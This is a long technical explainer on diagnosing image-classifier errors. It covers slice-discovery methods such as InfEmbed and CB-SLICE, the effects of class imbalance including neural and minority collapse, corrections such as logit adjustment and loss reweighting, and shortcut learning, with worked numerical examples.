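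PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues proposed in 2022, also fits a mixture of Gaussians, but in the classifier's own representation space. It reduces the vectors to two dimensions and adds the classifier's confidence as a third. This makes the slices easy to plot, but de Bodt and colleagues advise against basing further analysis on two-dimensional coordinates.

### Failure directions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction in CLIP's space instead of a cluster. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to find the flat boundary that best separates the images the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. The failure direction is perpendicular to this boundary, and the further an image lies along it, the more it resembles the classifier's errors. Because CLIP also represents text in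 the same space, the method can caption the direction with the phrases that lie furthest along it.

A direction gives every image a score, so it can rank new images and show which training images to give more weight. But each class has only one direction, so if a classifier fails on both foals and horses on sand, the direction will mix the two causes.

### InfEmbed: wrong for the same reason

All these methods assume that similar images fail for similar reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, tried to define "the same reason" directly, by tracing errors back to the training images. Their method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image t would change if someone retrained the network without training image r:

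I(r, t) = g_rᵀ H⁻¹ g_t

Here g is the gradient of an image's loss, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the network's weights, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. Two errors share a cause if the same training images influenced them in similar ways.

A full list of influences is too long to cluster because it has one number for each training image. InfEmbed therefore approximates H and computes a short vector for each image, so that the dot product of two vectors gives the influence of one image on the other. Wang and colleagues proved that images with similar short vectors also have similar full lists of influences. InfEmbed then groups the short vectors with ordinary k-means clustering.

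The method is easiest to understand if we consider only the head. Two test images with vectors z and z′ then tend to share a slice when

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (z · z′)

is large, where y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and p lists the predicted probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives one horse a probability of 0.2 for horse and 0.8 for bird. Its y − p is (0.8, −0.8). Another horse with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 has (0.7, −0.7), and the first product is 1.12. A bird that the classifier calls a horse with probability 0.7 has (−0.7, 0.7), and the product is −1.12. The two mistaken horses attract each other, while the mistaken bird goes elsewhere even if its vector is identical to theirs. A confident correct prediction has y − p close to zero and so has little pull either way.

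InfEmbed thus separates different kinds of error, as Domino does, but has no γ to tune. The formula shows that InfEmbed still depends on similarity in the classifier's own representation space when it uses only the head's gradients. Including the gradients of earlier layers lets it use other information too. Wang and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods on a benchmark by Eyuboglu and colleagues and on SpotCheck, by Plumb and colleagues. A variant keeps splitting clusters until it finds slices above a size and below an accuracy that the user chooses.

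InfEmbed explains a group of errors by a pattern of influence from training images rather than by an attribute such as "on sand", so someone still has to look at the images and work out what they have in common.

### CB-SLICE: slices made of named concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, ICML 2026) avoids this last step by using a concept bottleneck model, a network whose representation consists of named concepts. The model first predicts a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as "medium size", "black bill" and "lake", and its head then predicts the class from those concepts alone. If the class is wrong, either some concepts are wrong or the head has combined them badly.

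**Choosing concepts.** For each misclassified image, CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time and measures how much the predicted class probabilities change. Write c for the predicted probability of a concept, ŷ for the original class probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ for the class probabilities with the concept set to "no" and "yes". The score is

T = (1 − c) · D(ŷ₀, ŷ) + c · D(ŷ₁, ŷ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. CB-SLICE averages the score over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

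This score can miss confident mistakes. The head receives each concept as yes or no. If "lake" has a probability of 0.6, the head receives "yes", so setting it to "yes" changes nothing and only the first term counts, with a weight of 0.4. If the network wrongly predicts a lake with a probability of 0.99, that weight is only 0.01, even if correcting the concept would fix the error. Still, the filter improved every measure when Konforti and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds.

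To form slices, CB-SLICE next converts the probabilities of the chosen concepts to logits, log(c / (1 − c)), which spread out values near 0 and 1. For example, a probability of 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians to the logits of the misclassified images only. Two small classifiers, trained at the same time, predict an image's true concepts and its predicted concepts from its slice membership. This pushes the mixture towards slices in which the same concepts are mispredicted in the same way.

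**Naming slices.** To describe a slice, CB-SLICE again changes one concept at a time, but now measures how much this changes the image's probability of belonging to the slice. The concepts with the largest effect become the slice's keywords. Each keyword shows whether the network predicted the concept as present or absent, and whether that prediction was correct.

**Ranking slices.** The last step puts the most useful slices first:

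score = (1 − e^(−N/τ)) · ½ · (MC + (1 + SC)/2)

N is the number of images in the slice, and τ here sets how strongly the score penalises small slices. MC measures how consistently the slice's images receive the same wrong label, from 0 (evenly spread over all classes) to 1 (always the same). SC is the average cosine similarity between the images and the slice's centre. Suppose there are two classes, 90% of a slice's images receive the same wrong label, and SC is 0.8. Then MC is 0.53 and the second factor is 0.72. The score is 0.45 if N equals τ and 0.68 if N is three times τ.

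Konforti and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA, a set of cats and dogs called MetaShift, and MNIST-Sum, where the network adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. In MNIST-Sum they coloured 90% of the (1, 1) pairs red and made (2, 2) pairs rare. These are the precision-at-10 scores for models that learned the concepts first and the classes afterwards:

| Dataset | Spotlight | GEORGE | Domino | CB-SLICE |
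|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE's slices were also purer as a whole. On Waterbirds, 70% of the images in its matched slices belonged to the planted slices, compared with 17% for Domino. The Waterbirds results hardly changed with a different network design.

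Part of this advantage comes from the set-up. CB-SLICE was applied only to errors, which Konforti and colleagues suggest is one reason for its success. On Waterbirds, the accuracies they report imply about 115 errors among 3,696 validation images. A random sample of those errors would be about 24% land birds on water and 20% water birds on land, compared with about 4% and 1% in a random sample of all the images. CB-SLICE also had ten slices to match against the planted ones, while Domino had four.

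Even more importantly, CB-SLICE received labels for the attributes it was supposed to discover. The concepts for Waterbirds included the backgrounds, and those for MNIST-Sum included "red". Domino, GEORGE and Spotlight did not need such labels. The comparison therefore shows that CB-SLICE is good at selecting the relevant attribute from a list, which is easier than finding one that nobody has thought of.

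The keywords give more detail than a caption. One Waterbirds slice contained land birds that the network had classified as water birds. Background alone doesn't seem to explain the error, since the network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. The keywords pointed to the concept "medium size", which the network had predicted wrongly for these birds. About 94% of the birds labelled as medium-sized were water birds, so the wrong size prediction and the background together probably caused the error.

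In other slices, all the keywords were right but the class was wrong. In MNIST-Sum, the network read both digits of the uncoloured (1, 1) pairs correctly but gave the wrong sum, because such pairs were rare in training. This resembles a boundary error, since the concepts are right and the fault is in the head. In another slice, the network had read a 3 as a 2. That looks like a shape confusion, and Konforti and colleagues suggest adding more varied 3s to the training set.

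The method has two limits. First, it clusters only errors, so it doesn't show how often the classifier succeeds on similar images. A large slice of errors with the keyword "lake" may only mean that lakes are common, so we still need to compare accuracy with and without the attribute. Second, the explanation applies to the concept bottleneck model, which can behave differently from the classifier we want to repair. On images of water birds on land, an ordinary network was 75% accurate, compared with 48% for the concept model in the table.

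### Removing the class, or adding other data

An image's class often dominates its vector, which can hide the surroundings. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the class mean from each image's CLIP vector and clusters the residuals. If a vector is roughly the sum of an object and its surroundings, removing the average object should leave the surroundings. A language model then describes what ten images from each cluster have in common.

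On 887 test images of 93 dog breeds, this produced nine clusters, including dogs in snow, dogs lying on furniture and dogs at shows, and left 53% of the images unclustered. The classifier was 90% accurate overall but only 71% accurate on one cluster of blurry images with cluttered backgrounds. That cluster had only 14 images, four of them misclassified. At a 10% error rate, about 4% of clusters that size would have four or more errors by chance, and there were nine clusters, so the result is only suggestive.

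The method gave clearer results when Alblas and colleagues deliberately damaged the images, which cut accuracy to 38%. It sorted the images into three clusters: artificial snow and rain, black bars, and a mixture of motion blur and partial blackouts. It added little on frames from three videos of military vehicles in Ukraine, where the clusters mostly matched the videos.

Alblas and colleagues note that subtracting the class mean needs each class to appear in varied surroundings, a condition that fails when there is a shortcut. Suppose 95% of horses stand on grass and 95% of birds on sand. The horse mean is then horse + 0.95 grass + 0.05 sand, so a horse on sand has the residual 0.95 (sand − grass). A bird on sand has the residual 0.05 (sand − grass), so the two images end up far apart even though they share a background. The residual thus shows how unusual the surroundings are for the class.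 This helps find exceptions to a shortcut but can mislead if we take each cluster to be a type of background.

Medical images often come with written reports and technical records, which can also help. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to chest X-rays by joining the vectors of the image, the report and the record. They planted one error slice of each of Domino's three types and trained 100 small classifiers for each. These are some of the average precision-at-10 scores:

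| Input | Correlated attribute | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and record | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Record only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| All errors together, no slices | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The score of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because the rare subclass consisted of X-rays taken from the side, and the record includes the angle. With wrong labels, the image-only version did no better than treating all the errors as one set. In a preliminary run, clustering only the misclassified images of each class more than doubled precision for nearly every type of input, which fits CB-SLICE's advantage from using only errors.

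### GH-ESD: starting from a hypothesis

A method can also start with a description and then look for images that match it. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them. A language model proposes causes of failure from general knowledge and descriptions of the dataset. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more common as the fit improves.

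Hypotheses written in words can express causes, including shape confusions, that clusters and lists of attributes handle badly. One of the slices GH-ESD confirmed was "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks". It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. On a benchmark where experts had defined the slices by hand, GH-ESD scored 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of attributes.

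The test for a trend slides a window along the ranked objects and keeps the steepest slope, which favours chance patterns. This probably did little harm, because Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same results when they used a rank correlation with a significance test instead.

Scores from different papers are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues report a precision-at-10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 to 0.72, but they had resampled the validation images so that water birds on land were as rare as in training, which probably made these birds harder to find.

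### Which space to search

Researchers disagree about whether to look for groups of errors in the classifier's own representation space or in that of an outside network such as CLIP. The classifier's space contains the features its head uses. An outside space is often better organised, and groups found in CLIP's space are easy to describe in words, but grouping in an outside space may pick out an attribute unrelated to the errors.

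The main evidence for using outside networks comes from Eyuboglu and colleagues, who kept Domino's mixture model and changed only the vectors. On photographs, CLIP's vectors beat the classifier's own by nearly 15 percentage points. But BiT, a network pretrained on images without text, did as well as CLIP in their tests on trained classifiers. The advantage therefore seems to come from broader training rather than from language, although language is still needed to name the slices.

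Jain and colleagues found the same pattern, with an outside image network only slightly worse than CLIP. They explain that the classifier's own space suits their method poorly because an SVM trained there mostly reproduces the classifier's confidence. The classifier had also fitted its training images perfectly, so the SVM predicted that the classifier would get all of them right, including those from the subclass on which it failed. The SVM therefore couldn't be used to decide which training images to give more weight.

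The gap between CLIP and the classifier's own vectors was much smaller for correlated attributes. On chest X-rays, the classifier's vectors were the worst choice for rare subclasses and wrong labels but competitive for correlated attributes. This makes sense because a classifier that relies on a shortcut has to represent it, but may never have learned the features that distinguish a rare subclass.

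The results of Sohoni and colleagues fit this explanation less well. On CelebA, replacing the classifier's vectors with BiT's raised the purity of the cluster of blond men from 14% to 93%, though its coverage fell from 88% to 68%. But GEORGE worked better with the classifier's own vectors on Waterbirds, the skin lesions and a set of handwritten digits. Both CelebA and Waterbirds involve an attribute correlated with the label, so we can't predict from the type of cause alone which space will work better.

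An outside network must also represent the subject matter well. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained their own networks on X-rays and radiologists' reports. Alblas and colleagues suspect that CLIP's poor representation of military vehicles contributed to their weak results.

The captions that describe each group of errors are the least reliable part of these methods. Konforti and colleagues compared explanations for a slice of misclassified women in CelebA. Domino's method produced "man", and another captioning method produced "native". Both captions came from networks that had no access to how the classifier made its predictions. CB-SLICE avoids this problem but requires a different classifier and a list of concepts prepared in advance.

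It seems best to search both the classifier's own space and an outside space when possible. If a slice appears in the outside space, we can check whether its images also lie close together in the classifier's space by measuring what share of their neighbours come from the same slice. If they do lie close together, the classifier at least represents something they have in common. If they don't, the shared attribute may be irrelevant, or the classifier may have failed because it never learned to represent it. To tell these apart, we have to change the attribute or the training data and see whether the errors change.

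## How does class imbalance misplace images, and what corrects it?

Class imbalance is the easiest cause to check for, because it only requires counting the training labels for each class. But imbalance affects both the classifier's head and the layers before it, so a low count doesn't show where the errors arise. In the head, common classes get larger weights or biases, which causes boundary errors. In the earlier layers, a rare class gets a cluster that is too narrow or too close to another one, so new images of the class fall outside it, causing placement errors.

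### Why the head favours common classes

The head's scores, also called logits, become probabilities when we take the exponential of each one and divide by the total:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for an image's true class, averaged over the training images. If we raise the bias b_c slightly, this average changes at the rate

(average of p_c over the training images) − n_c / N

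where n_c is the number of training images in class c and N is the total. The bias settles when the rate reaches zero, so the average probability that the classifier gives to a class ends up equal to the class's share of the training data.

Suppose a dataset has 99 horses for every bird. An image that fits both classes equally well should get a probability of 99% for horse, so its horse score must be log 99 ≈ 4.6 higher than its bird score. If new images have the same mix of classes, horse is the most accurate guess. Favoring horses becomes a problem when birds are more common in use than in training, or when missing a bird is worse than missing a horse. The longer weight vectors that Kang and colleagues found for common classes also shift the scores toward those classes.

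### The arrangement that balanced training approaches

In the balanced networks that Papyan and colleagues trained, the last layer approached a symmetric arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four properties:

1. The training images of each class converge on a single point, their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths, and the angles between them are equal and as wide as possible.
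3. Each class's weight vector in the head points the same way as its class mean.
4. The head gives the same answers as the nearest-mean rule.

For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(K − 1). The sum of K unit vectors with the same angle θ between every pair has squared length K + K(K − 1) cos θ. This can't be negative, so cos θ can't be less than −1/(K − 1). The angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.

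Neural collapse describes the training images, so its fourth property rules out boundary errors only for them. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) cites experiments on three standard datasets in which the test images did not collapse.

Hong and Ling studied unequal class sizes in a simplified model that ignores the pixels and lets training put each image's vector anywhere. Training minimises the average cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the lengths of the image vectors and the weight vectors. They proved that the first property holds under any imbalance but the second and third fail, and that the angles between classes depend on the class sizes. A rare class's training images can therefore cluster as tightly as a common class's, even if the network misclassifies new images of the rare class.

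### When rare classes merge

In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted a more extreme distortion from a similar model and then found it in real networks. They called it minority collapse. Once the ratio between the class sizes passes a threshold, the weight vectors of all the rare classes point in the same direction, so the head can no longer tell these classes apart. They trained a VGG13 network on CIFAR-10 with seven classes of 5,000 images and three smaller ones. As they shrank the small classes, the average cosine between those classes' weight vectors rose to 1 at about the ratio the model predicted. Even below the threshold, these vectors were closer together than those of the common classes.

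This happens because separating two rare classes requires longer vectors, which the penalty discourages, but hardly lowers the average loss, since the two classes have so few images. When separating them would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, the network minimizes the total by treating them as one class.

Hong and Ling worked out exactly where this happens for two class sizes. Let n_B be the number of images in each rare class, N the total number of images, and λ the strength of the penalty (the square root of the penalty on the weights times the penalty on the image vectors). The rare classes merge when

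λ > √n_B / N

With five common and five rare classes, n_B = 100 images per rare class and λ = 0.005, the rare classes merge once each common class has more than 300 images, a ratio of only 3 to 1. Hong and Ling confirmed this threshold with a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10. At a much larger ratio, all ten classes merge, though real networks reached that point at a smaller ratio than the theory predicts.

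That penalty is very strong, however. In other experiments Hong and Ling used λ ≈ 0.00003, for which the formula gives a threshold of about 630 to 1. We therefore can't tell from the ratio between class sizes alone whether rare classes have merged, but we can easily check by computing the cosines between their weight vectors.

Collecting more data with the same mix of classes helps only slowly. Hong and Ling proved that the symmetric arrangement returns as the dataset grows, if the penalty shrinks in proportion. But their bound on the remaining distortion falls as 1/log N, so going from ten thousand images to a million lowers the bound by about a third.

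Rare classes can also merge in a network trained without a head. Contrastive learning pulls the vectors of similar images together and pushes those of other images apart. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) studied one common class alongside several equally rare ones. It proved that the rare classes must merge under the most widely used contrastive loss if the common class makes up at least 92.92% of the data, or 94.38% if training only pushes apart images from different classes. At 92.92%, the common class has about 26 times as many images as each rare class when there are three classes in total, and about 118 times as many when there are ten.

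Merging can happen at milder imbalance than these figures suggest, because they are sufficient but not necessary conditions. In an experiment with 2,700, 150 and 150 photographs from three CIFAR-10 classes, the two rare classes merged even though the common class made up only 90% of the data. With 1,500, 750 and 750 photographs, the rare classes stayed apart, but the angle between them was 93° or 102°, depending on which images training pushed apart, instead of the 120° of a balanced dataset. Changing the head cannot separate rare classes that have merged completely in the features.

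### Why new images miss a rare class's cluster

Most rare classes never merge, but their new images are still misplaced. An experiment from the early 2020s gives a rough estimate of how much of the lost accuracy is due to the features. A ResNet-32 network trained on all of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class, reached an average per-class accuracy of 92.7%. The same design reached 72.6% when class sizes ranged from 5,000 images down to 50. Freezing the second network and retraining its head on the vectors it produced for the full, balanced training set raised accuracy to between 78% and 80%.

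The head therefore accounted for roughly a third of the 20-point loss, and the features for the rest. That third overstates what retraining the head can recover in practice, since someone who has only 50 images of a class can't retrain the head on 5,000. The network had learned almost all its training images, including the rare ones, but it generalised poorly to new ones. Accuracy on trucks, the smallest class, was 62%, compared with 94% for the network trained on 5,000 trucks.

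The researchers measured what the network relied on by multiplying each coordinate of an image's vector by the matching weight in the head, which gives that coordinate's contribution to the score. The largest average contribution was about 8.3 in the four smallest classes and 2.6 in the six largest classes. For over 90% of the training images in the four smallest classes, two coordinates were enough to beat the strongest rival class. The weights were fairly small (about 1.2 for the strongest features of the two smallest classes), so the high contributions came mainly from large values in the image vectors.

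The network recognised a rare class by a few very strong responses. When it misclassified test images from the rare classes, many of those classes' main features were only about half as strong as in training. This is consistent with the training images of trucks forming a narrow cluster at large values on a few coordinates, which a truck with an unusual shape or angle doesn't reach. Photographs of house numbers and faces showed similar patterns.

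### Telling the two effects apart

A simple test for imbalance compares the head's accuracy on held-out images of the rare classes with that of the nearest-class-mean rule on the same vectors. The rule ignores class size, so it removes the head's preference for common classes. In a balanced network close to neural collapse, the two would agree, so a gap that appears mainly in the rare classes is a sign of imbalance.

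It helps to add a third number, the accuracy of a linear probe trained on balanced samples ("New head" in the table). Suppose a classifier confuses foxes, a rare class, with dogs. These are some possible accuracies on foxes:

| Existing head | Nearest mean | New head | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 76% | The foxes lie in the right place, and the head favours dogs |
| 40% | 42% | 43% | Many foxes lie among the dogs, and a new head can't separate them |
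| 40% | 42% | 70% | The vectors separate foxes from dogs, but in directions that barely affect the distances |
| 40% | 20% | 42% | The fox mean is a poor summary of the class |

Changing the head should be enough in the first and third cases, but the second requires better features. The last case can arise when the foxes form two clusters or when there are too few to locate the mean.

A class mean computed from few images is uncertain. If the images of a class have an average squared distance V from their true mean, the mean of n random images has an average squared distance V/n from it. With five images this is a fifth of V, enough to make some well-placed foxes look like placement errors. Training images can also give a misleading mean, because they cluster more tightly than new images and perhaps in a different place. With enough held-out images, it is better to compute the means from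 those, leaving out the image being tested.

Accuracy on foxes alone can mislead too, since a rule that labels every animal a fox would score 100%. If the nearest-mean rule gains 35 points on foxes but loses 30 on dogs, the two clusters overlap and the rule has mostly moved the border between them. The test also needs enough images, because with 20 held-out foxes, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 11 points.

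When no images can be held out, the neighbours of the training images can give a rough idea of which classes the model will confuse. Dablain, Bellinger and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable ML for Imbalanced Data*, sort each class into safe images, which lie among their own class; border images, which lie near another class; rare images, which form small sub-groups; and outliers, which may be noise. They report that the training data alone can show which classes are likely to cause the most false positives for a given class. This probably works best before training has gone too far, because every training image looks safe if each class has collapsed to a separate point.

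### Correcting the head

The cheapest repair is logit adjustment, which subtracts the log of each class's share of the training data from its score:

s′_c = s_c − log π_c

where π_c = n_c / N. Suppose the common class makes up 0.99 of the training data and the rare class 0.01, and an image has scores of 3.0 and 0.5:

| Class | Share π | Score | log π | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.99 | 3.0 | −0.01 | 3.01 |
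| Rare | 0.01 | 0.5 | −4.61 | 5.11 |

The rare class now wins. The probabilities change from 92% for the common class to 89% for the rare one.

This follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of a class given an image is proportional to the class's share, π_c, times the probability of such an image within the class. Subtracting log π_c removes the share and leaves only the second factor, as though the classes had been equally common.

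But if the rare class makes up 1% of the population and the original probabilities were accurate, 92% of the images with these scores belong to the common class, and the adjustment would mislabel them all as rare. The adjustment makes sense if we want equal accuracy for every class, or if the classes will be equally common in use. For any other mix, we can add the log of each class's expected share to its adjusted score. If the rare class will make up 10% of new images, the scores become 2.90 for the common class and 2.80 for the rare one, so the classifier picks the common class.

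Logit adjustment relies on the probabilities being roughly right. A network that has nearly memorised its training set may give scores that differ by 15 or 20, and a correction of 4.6 then changes few labels. One can also adjust the scores during training. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, describe a version that divides each score by a number that depends on the sizes of the two classes involved. They note that nobody has proved this version leads to neural collapse.

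Retraining the head on balanced samples, as Kang and colleagues did, is more flexible than logit adjustment because it can change the directions of the weight vectors as well as the biases. It also does not need accurate probabilities, and it can help against some shortcuts. However, the new head is trained repeatedly on the few images of a rare class and can overfit to them. If logit adjustment works as well on held-out images, there is little reason to retrain.

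### Correcting the features

Correcting placement errors requires changing how the whole network is trained. One option is resampling by class, which shows the images of rare classes more often. In the dataset with 1,280 images in its largest class and 5 in its smallest, sampling every class equally shows each of those 5 images 256 times as often as an image from the largest class. The network still trains on only 5 different images of the smallest class, so it can memorise them without learning what other images of that class look like.

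Resampling can prevent minority collapse without fully balancing the classes, as Hong and Ling point out. With five classes of 500 images and five of 100, the rare classes merge if the penalty λ exceeds √100 / 3,000 ≈ 0.0033. Showing each rare image twice during training raises the threshold to √200 / 3,500 ≈ 0.0040, which is enough to keep the rare classes apart at a penalty of 0.0038.

Another option is to give rare images more weight in the loss. Li and colleagues proved that the right weights can fully restore neural collapse. Training has to average the loss within each class and then across the classes, which gives each image a weight proportional to 1/n_c. If all vectors have length 1, the minimum of this loss is the symmetric arrangement, however unequal the classes are, as long as each has at least one image. (Classes with no images still end up with identical weight vectors.)

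Li and colleagues checked this with a ResNet18 on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. Using a variant of the cross-entropy loss, they found an average cosine of −0.111 between each class's weight vector and the means of the other classes, which matches the ideal of −1/9. With an ordinary average over all images, the cosines between classes ranged from about −0.3 for the most common classes to about 0.1 for the rarest.

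A symmetric arrangement of the training images does not guarantee good accuracy on new ones, though. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, compared several weighting schemes for a ResNet-32 network on CIFAR-100. These are some of the test accuracies, in per cent:

| Largest class ÷ smallest | No weights | Weights 1/n | Weights 1/√n | Wang and colleagues' weights |
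|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45.5 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 52.6 |
| 100 | 41.6 | 38.2 | 42.5 | 47.9 |
| 200 | 36.8 | 25.3 | 35.7 | 43.1 |

The 1/n weights, which restore neural collapse in theory, did worse than no weights on the two more imbalanced datasets. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two groups trained their networks differently. A plausible explanation is that large weights make the network fit the few rare images more closely without giving it any more information about the class.

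Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, offer another reason why weights can help less than expected. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70.

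In the mathematical model, the network learns to tell apart two classes of size n at a speed proportional to √n times their weight. Weights of 1/√n therefore make the speeds equal across class sizes, while weights of 1/n would favour the rare classes. But the model ends up with the same scores with or without weights, because it eventually fits every label exactly. The benefit of weighting is therefore temporary, so it helps to stop training early.

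Li and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the end of training because their vectors have a fixed length. The loss then can't reach zero, and the weights change where its minimum lies. Real networks fall between the two models, depending on how strongly training limits the vectors' lengths. The practical answer is to save the network at several points during training and compare its accuracy on held-out images of the rare classes.

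The weights that Wang and colleagues propose did best in the table, but it is not clear why. They argue that all classes should have the same average loss, because this is true under neural collapse. In its simplest form, their formula gives class c the weight L̄ / L_c, where L_c is the class's average loss in the current batch of training images and L̄ is the average over classes. A class with twice the average loss gets half the weight, although one would expect it to get more. The formula makes the weighted losses equal, but neural collapse requires the unweighted losses to be equal.

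A second factor gives more weight to classes that have appeared in fewer batches. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the first factor alone raised accuracy from 41.6% to 46.7%, the second alone to 45.4%, and both together to 47.9%. Wang and colleagues found that the class losses became more equal, so the method may work for reasons that the formula doesn't show. Their t-SNE plots also show tighter clusters, but t-SNE distorts cluster size.

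Adding more varied training images addresses the cause most directly. In the ResNet-32 experiment, randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised accuracy on the balanced dataset from 87.1% to 92.7%. In the unbalanced version, leaving these changes out hurt the rare classes most. New photographs should add more variety than altered copies, especially if they resemble the images that the classifier gets wrong. A few hundred more photographs of foxes in the same pose would increase the class's count without widening its cluster much. Counting images by class can also miss a rare group within a common class, such as horses on sand.

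### What the common classes lose

Most repairs for imbalance take some accuracy from the common classes. Wang and colleagues collected results on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes. They include three methods from 2025: IP-DPP, which trains in two stages, Focal-SAM, which changes the optimisation, and SEL, which uses data augmentation. GLMC is a method from 2023 that also uses augmentation. Accuracy is in per cent, on a test set where every class counts equally:

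| Method | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with Wang and colleagues' weights | 66.4 | 41.0 | 8.8 | 46.5 |
| IP-DPP | 59.7 | 50.8 | 32.4 | 51.7 |
| Focal-SAM | 63.9 | 52.2 | 34.4 | 54.3 |
| GLMC | 70.1 | 52.4 | 30.4 | 56.3 |
| GLMC with SEL | 68.7 | 54.4 | 38.3 | 57.2 |
| GLMC with Wang and colleagues' weights | 67.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 57.6 |

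Adding the weights to GLMC raised accuracy on rare classes by 8.6 points and lowered it on common classes by 3.1 points. The overall gain was only 1.3 points, and some of that may come from differences in training, because Wang and colleagues did not rerun GLMC without the weights on this dataset.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the images the classifier will be used on. If 85% of them come from common classes, 13% from medium ones and 2% from rare ones, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by about 2 points. That might still be acceptable if the rare classes are dangerous diseases, but probably not if they are unusual dog breeds in a photo album.

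The ordinary network got 8.8% of the rare images right even with the new weights, while GLMC got 30.4% right without them. GLMC differs from ordinary training in several ways, so we can't credit the whole gap to better features. But the result fits the ResNet-32 experiment, in which even an ideal new head recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy.

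## How does a shortcut in the training data pull images into the wrong cluster?

A training set can have the same number of images in every class and still be unbalanced within each class. Suppose it has 3,800 brown horses, 200 white horses, 3,800 white birds and 200 brown birds. Each of these four sets is a group, meaning that its images share both a class and another attribute. Counting the labels would not reveal the imbalance between groups, and logit adjustment would not correct it, because both classes have 4,000 images and their scores would change by the same amount. But colour predicts the label so well that a network can use it as a shortcut and place white horses in the bird cluster.

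### An example with two cues

Suppose the network can also use the animal's outline, which matches the class in 75% of the images. (In the rest, the animal is partly hidden or at an odd angle.) If colour and outline are independent within each class, the best way to combine them is to add their log-odds. A cue that agrees with the label with probability p gets the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

This is log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 for colour and log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 for outline. The score for "horse" is then

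score = 2.94c + 1.10s

where c is +1 for a brown animal and −1 for a white one, and s is +1 for a horse-like outline and −1 for a bird-like one. The classifier answers "horse" if the score is positive. These are the results for the 4,000 horses:

| Colour | Outline | Horses | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | horse-like | 2,850 | 4.0 | horse |
| Brown | bird-like | 950 | 1.8 | horse |
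| White | horse-like | 150 | −1.8 | bird |
| White | bird-like | 50 | −4.0 | bird |

The classifier mislabels every white horse and every brown bird because the outline can never outweigh the colour. Its overall accuracy is still 95%.

Suppose we balance the training set so that half the animals in each class are brown. Colour then gets a weight of log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, and the classifier uses only the outline. Accuracy on white horses rises from 0 to 75%, but accuracy on brown horses falls from 100% to 75%. On new images with the original mix of colours, overall accuracy falls from 95% to 75%. The classifier that relied on colour was the best possible one for that mix. As with class imbalance, whether a classifier is a good choice depends on the images it will be used on.

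The balance does not have to be perfect. Once colour agrees with the label in fewer than 75% of the images, the outline outweighs it and decides every case where the two disagree. Real networks combine many cues of varying strength, so they probably shift from colour to outline more gradually.

### Where the errors land

Suppose the network turns each image into the vector (2.94c, 1.10s), so the score is the sum of the two coordinates. The horse mean is then (2.65, 0.55) and the bird mean is (−2.65, −0.55). A white horse with a horse-like outline lies at (−2.94, 1.10), which is a clear placement error because that point is 5.62 from the horse mean and only 1.67 from the bird mean. There are 150 white horses and 950 white birds at the same point, so 86% of the horse's neighbours are birds. Colour mainly determines where an animal lies, and the outline moves it only a little within each colour.

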